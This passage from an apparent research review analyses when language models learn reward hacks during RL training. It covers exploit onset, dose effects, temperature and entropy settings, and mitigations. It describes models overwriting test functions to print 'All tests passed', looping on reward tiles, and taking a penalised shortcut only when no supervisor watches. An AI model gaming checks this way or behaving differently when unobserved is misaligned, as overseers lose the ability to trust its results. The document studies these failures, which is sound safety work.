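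The main comparison used three models with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits, and then trained with GRPO. Hacking rose later with 5% exploits than with 10% or 20%. The share also affected the level hacking reached in two of the models. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at 45–52% with the higher ones, whereas Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in all three cases.

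The share of exploits in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated unprompted in 1.2% of them, or about 190. Llama's hacking rate stayed below 20% during reinforcement learning. The rate reached about 80% when the fine-tuning data had 100 exploits among 2,000 solutions, or 5%. But the smaller dataset also contained far fewer honest examples, which may have left the model less able to solve the task honestly.

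Even the 1.2% was enough for Qwen2.5-7B to learn to hack. Its hacking rate began near zero, started to climb within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits before fine-tuning and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly.

Lyu and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same dose effect. In their main comparison, none of 112 combinations of run and pattern led to exploitation when the pattern made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning data, two did at 1.2%, and seven did at 4%. With so few events, the trend could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

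### Why a higher starting rate can come with a later onset

These results seem to conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate can take substantially longer to reach onset. Both can be true because *Countdown-Code* and the word experiment changed the frequency of an exploit while keeping most other conditions the same, whereas other differences between models or training setups can outweigh the starting rate.

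The advantage an exploit receives is one such difference. Suppose one model writes successful exploits in 1% of rollouts, mostly on problems where 90% of rollouts pass. Another writes them in 0.3% of rollouts, mostly on problems where 5% pass. Each exploit has an advantage of 0.33 in the first case and 4.36 in the second. Over 1,000 rollouts, the total is about 3.3 for the first model and 13 for the second, so training reinforces exploits about four times as strongly in the model that starts with fewer of them.

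Lyu and colleagues tested a score that combines these factors:

$$\frac{\hat p\,(a-q)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Here *p̂* is how often the model writes a pattern, *a* is how often the judge accepts it, and *q* is how often the judge accepts the model's responses overall. When a pattern that the model went on to exploit was paired with one that it did not, the starting frequency *p̂* ranked the exploited pattern higher in 84.7% of pairs, the product of *p̂* and *a* in 97.4%, and the full score in 99.3%. The full score did better mainly because of easy problems, where patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step never reached onset. On hard problems, one pattern reached onset with 1.92.

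The definition of a hack also weakens the link between starting rate and onset in the run_tests() environment. The initial rate counts both attempts that earn no reward from the loophole and correct programs that would have passed without a harmful test function. A model that often attempts the exploit but seldom succeeds would have a high hacking rate but give GRPO little to reinforce.

The rest of the task can change onset even when the exploit stays the same. Another Prime Intellect experiment kept the same hidden reward for the word "silver" but changed how the visible writing task was scored. The word reached half of responses at step 77 when seven writing rules gave partial credit and the model could still improve on them. It reached that level at step 47 when the model already followed the only rule, and at step 38 when the model had to follow every rule at once, which it almost never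 did.

Wang and colleagues found a larger gap between tasks. With a hidden bonus for particular words, exploit onset came at step 116 on instruction-following tasks but at step 460 on health questions, where the words were much more common in bad responses than in good ones early in training. The starting frequency of the words may also have differed, so this association may not explain the whole delay.

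Starting probability is therefore most useful for comparing exploits within one setup. To compare different models or tasks, a developer also needs to know how often the check accepts the exploit and how often other responses pass.

### Temperature after training

Khalifa and colleagues are among the few to report hacking rates at different temperatures, but they varied the temperature only when testing models that had finished training:

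| Model | Training | Hacking rate at temperature 0 | Hacking rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning only | 60.7% | 60.0% |

At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most likely token. The larger model almost always cheated by rewriting the test file, as in the fine-tuning examples, while the smaller one changed the target number to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues think the 11-point difference suggests that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning had narrowed the larger model to a single exploit.

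The exploit was already the larger model's usual response by the time of the test, so sampling at temperature 1 could only make the alternatives more frequent. The table therefore doesn't show that a higher temperature protects against exploits. Early in training, the exploit is one of the unlikely alternatives, so a higher temperature should make it more frequent. To learn how temperature affects discovery, researchers would have to vary it during training and record when the first rewarded exploit appears.

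### Forecasting onset from what a model knows about the check

A model may also have learned more about the check than its current hacking rate shows. Beigi and colleagues showed models from different points in training a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked each model whether the program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5, and the score is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4.

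In the main run, with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, this score passed 0.35 near step 124. Onset, at a hacking rate of 25%, followed about 40 steps later. The score also gave a rough forecast of the time remaining:

| Score | Time until hacking reaches 25% |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | more than 60 steps |
| 0.35 | about 40 steps |
| 0.55 | about 20 steps |

The score added information about future hacking that the current hacking rate did not provide. Twenty steps later, models that had hacked in under 5% of rollouts but had a high score reached an average hacking rate of 37%, compared with 25% for models that had hacked in 15–30% of rollouts but had a low score.

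Beigi and colleagues also separated knowledge from behaviour by changing the reward during training. At about step 180, they switched to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the incomplete tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The 3% may have been well above the model's original hacking rate, so some of this speed could come from a higher starting probability rather than retained knowledge.

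The score is a better guide to one model's progress than to differences between models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned ones. The 0.35 threshold describes these runs; the researchers did not fix it in advance as a warning level.

### Models that were slow to learn exploits

Some models barely learned to exploit flawed checks, even with a hint about the exploit in each prompt. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to produce exploits in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters through reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed check.

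The models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. This held across different hyperparameters and mixes of exploits, including in runs where the model could revise its first attempt after feedback. In an example run, the gap between the flawed and secure checks grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed check missed.

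Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the models could exploit but seldom did so unprompted. After training on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b both found about 35% of 13 new kinds when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b exploited the check in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI thinks this difference may explain the slow learning under reinforcement learning.

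However, other Qwen3 models learned to hack in most rollouts in *SimHack*. The variety of exploits may partly explain the different results. In the run_tests() environment, one trick works on every problem, so each reward reinforces the same behaviour. If 256 rollouts were spread evenly over 26 kinds of flawed check, each kind would get only about ten, and a reward for one trick might do little to encourage another.

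Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found the opposite pattern for GPT-OSS in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They first trained models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing three exploits. The documents taught the models about the exploits but mostly did not make the models more likely to use them. During reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt, both Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) learned to exploit the check, but GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b did not.

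When the prompts described the exploits, all four models learned to use them at most settings of the KL penalty, even though the prompts also asked them not to. The Olmo models started from checkpoints that had not been trained as assistants, while OpenAI had already finished training the GPT-OSS models, so model family may not explain the difference. Together with EleutherAI's results, this suggests that how readily a model exploits after fine-tuning on examples does not reliably predict how fast it will learn to exploit through reinforcement learning.

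### Variation between runs

Two runs with identical settings can also reach onset at very different times. *SimHack* gives the best estimate of this variation because it compared eight settings with ten runs each. Within a setting, the median onset of five runs differed from that of the other five by 23.5% on average. The difference was 8.8% for the easy-first order, 22.3% for 64 rollouts per prompt, 40.3% for 32 rollouts, and 44.5% when hack-prone problems came last.

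Onset times must vary more between single runs than between medians of five runs. If they were roughly normally distributed, an average difference of 23.5% between medians would imply a standard deviation of about 40% between single runs. Comparing one run at each of two settings would then rank the settings wrongly about three times in ten, even if one setting truly brought onset forward by 30%.

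This much variation would be surprising if onset depended only on collecting hundreds of independent rewards. The smallest number that Lyu and colleagues counted before onset was 234. If rewards arrived at random at a constant rate, the time needed to collect that many would vary by only about 7%. A 40% spread is closer to the variation in waiting for six rewards. A few early exploits might therefore strongly influence when onset occurs, because each one raises the chance of the next. *SimHack* used different models and exploits, so this is only a possible explanation.

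Chance matters less once an exploit is common. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, most passing responses were exploits from the start, and all five runs moved in the same direction. When Golechha and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning and no hints in the prompt, each model learned to exploit either in both of its runs or in neither. But with hints, the larger Olmo model in one run learned to exploit the check and then stopped doing so.

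Prime Intellect's word experiments are harder to judge because they appear to rest on single runs. In one comparison, adding an instruction not to write about metals moved the takeoff of "silver" from step 64 to step 41. In another comparison, a run with apparently similar settings and no such instruction reached the same level at step 58. Differences of a few steps may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 11 steps for "forgotten" and more than 100 for "Tuesday" is probably too large to be explained that way.

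## Tests of exploration settings, and exploits that win when honest solutions are not found

The waiting-time calculations assumed that the model already had an honest solution and that the exploit was rare. In some other tasks, a capable model tries the exploit first and seldom samples the intended behaviour. Too little exploration would then keep the model on the exploit, and more varied sampling might help it find the intended behaviour.

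### Exploits that come first

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for this effect in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. In Çağatan and Zhao's version, a language model reads a map drawn in text characters, writes out its reasoning and chooses one of four moves, up to 50 times per episode. The model is trained on an observed reward, while a separate hidden reward measures how well it does what the designers wanted. The prompt doesn't explain the goal.

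The experiments used GRPO, with groups of four episodes, to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored near the minimum on both rewards, so the later gap between the rewards came from training.

In the Boat Race environment, the model is supposed to circle a track, but it gets observed reward for entering certain arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile. Çağatan and Zhao also tested a much larger model without training it, and it circled the track as intended.

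| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | −24 | −23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | −35 | −29 |
| Both models after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completing laps | 24 | 48 |

Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure, in which the model settles on the nearest reward before trying a lap. But the table suggests that the reward design also contributes, because the loop earns almost as much as the laps. Under the original rules, entering an arrow tile clockwise adds 3 points and every move subtracts 1. The loop gains 1 point every two moves and a lap gains 4 points every eight moves, which is the same rate. Even if the model sampled a lap, GRPO would barely favor it over the loop, and the loop would tend to prevail because the model samples it more often.

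The reward also explains much of the results in the Absent Supervisor environment. A tile on the short route to the goal carries a penalty of 30 points. The hidden reward always includes the penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. After training, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model, whose training stopped early for lack of compute, had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Both gaps are about 15 points, which is the gap expected if the models crossed the tile in every unsupervised episode.

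The larger model must also have learned the safe route. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, so a model that always crossed the tile would average less than 35 after the penalties. An average of 40 is possible only if the model takes the detour in at least some supervised episodes. It apparently took the shortcut in the others because the shortcut earned more, and further exploration would not change that.

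Island Navigation is a better example of too little exploration, although it doesn't strictly involve an exploit, because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. Most of the trained models walked into the water, which ends the episode quickly and loses fewer points than a long search. Reaching the goal would earn about 45 points, so a single success would have a large advantage over the other three episodes in its group. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal, but other runs of the same model did not.

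### An entropy bonus and a prompt to explore

Çağatan and Zhao then tried to make the models explore more. With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the models settled on the same behaviour as before in every environment except Distributional Shift, where training already worked. With a coefficient of 0.1, they produced incoherent text and their reward fluctuated at large negative values. The change was similarly abrupt in the earlier toy example of an entropy bonus.

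The paper omits the training curves for these runs because the curves with a coefficient of 0.01 looked like those of the main runs and the runs at 0.1 produced only collapsed text. Readers therefore can't check whether the weaker bonus made the exploit appear a few steps earlier or later. The two coefficients also differ by a factor of ten, so a value between them might have worked better, as might an adaptive coefficient.

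Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the bonus varies individual tokens, whereas escaping an exploit takes a sustained change in behavior. Suppose the safe route needs five unusual moves in a row and the model chooses each with a probability of 10%. The model would take that route about once in 100,000 episodes. If a bonus raised each probability to 15%, the model would still take it only about once in 13,000 episodes. Much of the added entropy may not affect the moves, because the model writes out its reasoning before each one and can word the same plan in many ways.

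In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration made the model explore more at first and take longer to converge, but it still settled on the same shortcut. The prompt told the model to value information, to consider unvisited parts of the map and to accept that a worse-looking path might lead to a better result later. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two did not prevent the shortcut, and neither did GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken from the same position.

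This is the most direct test of an entropy bonus on exploitable tasks among the studies discussed here, but it shows little about how a bonus affects discovery. The models found the shortcut and the loop almost immediately, so a bonus could not have sped up discovery much. Varying individual tokens could also matter much more in coding than in these navigation tasks, because a coding exploit may need only one unusual choice at the start of a program.

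### An exploit that failed before it worked

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, tracked a coding exploit that two models attempted from the start but could not at first carry out. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They used the rewards and loophole from the run_tests() environment in *SimHack*, so a program could pass by replacing the test function with its own. The prompt never asked the models to do this.

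In roughly the first ten steps, many programs replaced the test function, but most of these attempts failed because the models filled the new function with real test cases that their own programs could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to replacing the test function, this time with one that only printed a message such as "All tests passed", and this exploit came to dominate. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases in five runs of each model.

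A few of the early attempts may have succeeded, so the models could have discovered the exploit well before it took over. At first they lacked a version that worked reliably. Wu and Tang suggest that solving problems honestly taught the models what a passing program looks like and so improved the later exploit, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is the update rule. Attempts with real test cases usually failed and lost probability, while a function that only prints a message passed whenever the model wrote it.

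To find out why the models returned to the exploit, Wu and Tang first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to the exploit. Llama, which solved fewer problems correctly, still returned to it.

Models may attempt fewer exploits on easier problems, as well as finding more honest solutions. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models text-based puzzles and a file system that contained the answer and a usable bug. Most of the models exploited the answer or the bug more often as the puzzles became harder, although no training took place. Phi-4-mini's return to honest solving could therefore be partly due to the model attempting fewer exploits.

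A second experiment avoids this problem by leaving the tasks unchanged. Wu and Tang limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. In both models, the honest phase was shorter and the exploit took over earlier when the limit was lower.

The cap on correct rollouts mainly reduces how much honest solutions are reinforced. It does not affect what the model samples in the current batch, and the check rewards an exploit as much as before. If exploits spread only because the model kept finding and repeating them, the cap should make little difference. The earlier takeover therefore supports the idea that honest solutions compete with exploits. It also fits the growth condition of Moya and colleagues, under which an exploit's growth depends on its share of the passing responses.

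The result does not show how the competition works, because that depends on when the trainer drops the surplus correct rollouts. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains eight honest solutions, one exploit and seven failures. If the trainer drops the honest solutions after computing advantages, the exploit's advantage stays at 0.88. If it drops them before, the exploit is the only one of the remaining eight rollouts that passes, and its advantage rises to 2.65. In that case, the cap would strengthen the exploit directly as well as weaken its competitors.

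### Making the exploit less rewarding

Wu and Tang also reduced the reward for exploits. They compared the models' activations on pairs of sentences about taking a shortcut and doing a task properly. This gave them a direction in activation space that tracked test rewriting during training. They then scored each rollout along this direction and reduced the reward of those with above-average scores.

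| Model | Training | Hacking rate | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Tests protected | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Tests writable | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Tests writable, reward reduced | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tests protected | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tests writable | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tests writable, reward reduced | 15.1% | 5.1% |

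The hacking rate was measured when the model could rewrite the tests, and the last column when it could not. When exploits earned less reward, both models recovered most of the honest ability they would have gained with protected tests.

The size of the reduction mattered a great deal. The method multiplies the reward by

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)$$

where *z* is the rollout's score in standard deviations above the group's mean and σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive *z*. For a successful exploit with *z* = 1, setting α to 1 cuts the reward from 3.5 to 0.94. This is still more than the 0.5 that an ordinary failed program earns, so the exploit keeps its edge over honest attempts that fail. With α at 2, the reward falls to −1.62. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate dropped from 84.0% to 24.9% between these two settings. On problems that a model can rarely solve, a small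 penalty may leave the exploit as the best available option.

Prime Intellect saw a similar effect in its experiments with the word "silver" when it added a rule against words containing the letter "v". The rule made the hack more likely to take hold, apparently because it made the visible task harder to improve on than the hidden reward. A shortage of honest solutions may also explain why hacking began early under the easy-first curriculum of Deng and colleagues.

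None of these experiments changed how much the model explored. They imply that exploration could delay an exploit if it helps the model find honest solutions early enough, but a developer would still have to test whether a given temperature or entropy bonus does so.

### Temperature on rewards that a model can game

Two studies varied the sampling temperature during training and tracked how models came to game the reward. In both, the reward came from the model's own outputs instead of an external check.

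In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Their main method, majority voting, rewards each response whose final answer matches the most common answer in its group. If most responses agree on a wrong answer, those responses earn full reward. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as in training with known answers. Later it fell while the reward kept rising, which He and colleagues call collapse.

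At temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8, the model settled early on answers that could be wrong. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the best accuracy, and 1.0 gave the best balance. Collapse came sooner with more rollouts per prompt, within 220 steps with 16 rollouts and within 180 steps with 32. Runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass through the data, about 270 steps.

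Lower temperatures and larger groups can have the same effect, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.4, the correct answer with probability 0.3, and three other wrong answers with probability 0.1 each. The table shows how often the correct answer gets more votes than the leading wrong one, assuming temperature acts on the answer as a single choice.

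| Rollouts per prompt | Temperature | Correct answer ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 29% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 32 | 1.0 | 22% |

When the most likely answer is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the model sample that answer more often, and using larger groups makes other answers less likely to outnumber it by chance. Both changes make training reinforce the same wrong answer more consistently.

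With majority voting, the wrong answer is already common, and a larger group mainly makes it more certain to win the vote. The effect of group size therefore does not confirm the *SimHack* result on rollouts, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the discovery of rare exploits. The temperature comparison is also about how a common error spreads, not how a rare exploit is first sampled.

He and colleagues also tested four rewards for confidence. A temperature of 1.2 considerably delayed collapse for three of them, which were based on token entropy, the average log-probability of the response and its total probability. For the fourth, which measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, the same temperature kept entropy high but gave lower accuracy than 1.0. Nearly all settings eventually degraded. Even a run that combined the most stable choices for majority voting collapsed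 after about 1,000 steps.

The number of updates per batch had a larger effect than temperature. With majority voting, splitting each batch of 64 into mini-batches of one made the model collapse within 20 steps, and a single update per batch was the most stable. Extra updates change other things besides clipping, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of clipping.

### A second temperature test, on code

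Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, ran a similar comparison on 6,753 programming problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They rewarded the model for confidence rather than for passing unit tests. In their main runs, the model became confident mostly by giving up long reasoning, and its average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer within 100 steps.

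The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench at its peak and at the end of each run.

| Reward | Peak at 0.8 | End at 0.8 | Peak at 1.2 | End at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution | 15.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 11.0% |
| Low token entropy | 15.9% | 12.8% | 15.2% | 11.7% |
| High log-probability | 15.2% | 12.9% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.6% | 13.4% | 15.6% | 11.8% |

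All four rewards led to collapse at both temperatures, and the hotter runs always finished with lower scores. The differences are small, between 0.8 and 1.8 points on a benchmark of 279 problems with four attempts each. The runs also ran for different numbers of steps, and a longer run has more time to degrade. Jin and colleagues still recommend a high temperature and early stopping for developers who use these rewards.

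These results don't directly contradict those of He and colleagues, because a run can collapse later and still end lower, and the models, tasks and run lengths differed. But together, the results give no consistent answer on whether a higher temperature protects a model.

Both studies provide little evidence about temperature in ordinary RLVR, because rewards for confidence or agreement encourage the model to become less varied, and raising the temperature works directly against that incentive. A unit test gives a hard-coded program the same reward however confident the model was, so the same temperature could have a different effect. When Jin and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on real test cases, entropy stayed high and performance did not collapse with 8, 12 or 16 rollouts, but they did not count exploits in those runs.

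### Clipping limits and novelty bonuses

None of the studies discussed here varied clip-higher or a novelty bonus on an exploitable task and measured the discovery or onset of exploits, though such tests may exist. The closest result on clipping comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained with real test cases, three passes over each batch and a clipping constant of 10. Benchmark accuracy ended at 17.7%, compared with 15.4% for their usual settings. They also changed the number of passes, so the difference may not be due to clipping, and benchmark accuracy does not show whether the model was exploiting its training tests.

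None of the studies covered here isolates the effect of temperature, clipping, an entropy bonus or a novelty bonus on when a rare exploit first appears in RLVR. A direct test could use the run_tests() environment and change one setting at a time, keeping the problem order and the number of rollouts fixed. It would need to record the exploit's first discovery as well as its onset.

Such a test would also need about 28 runs per setting to detect a 30% shift in onset four times out of five, if onset varies by about 40% between identical runs, as the *SimHack* data suggest. With ten runs per setting, the number Deng and colleagues used for their main comparison, it would detect only shifts of about 50% or more that reliably.
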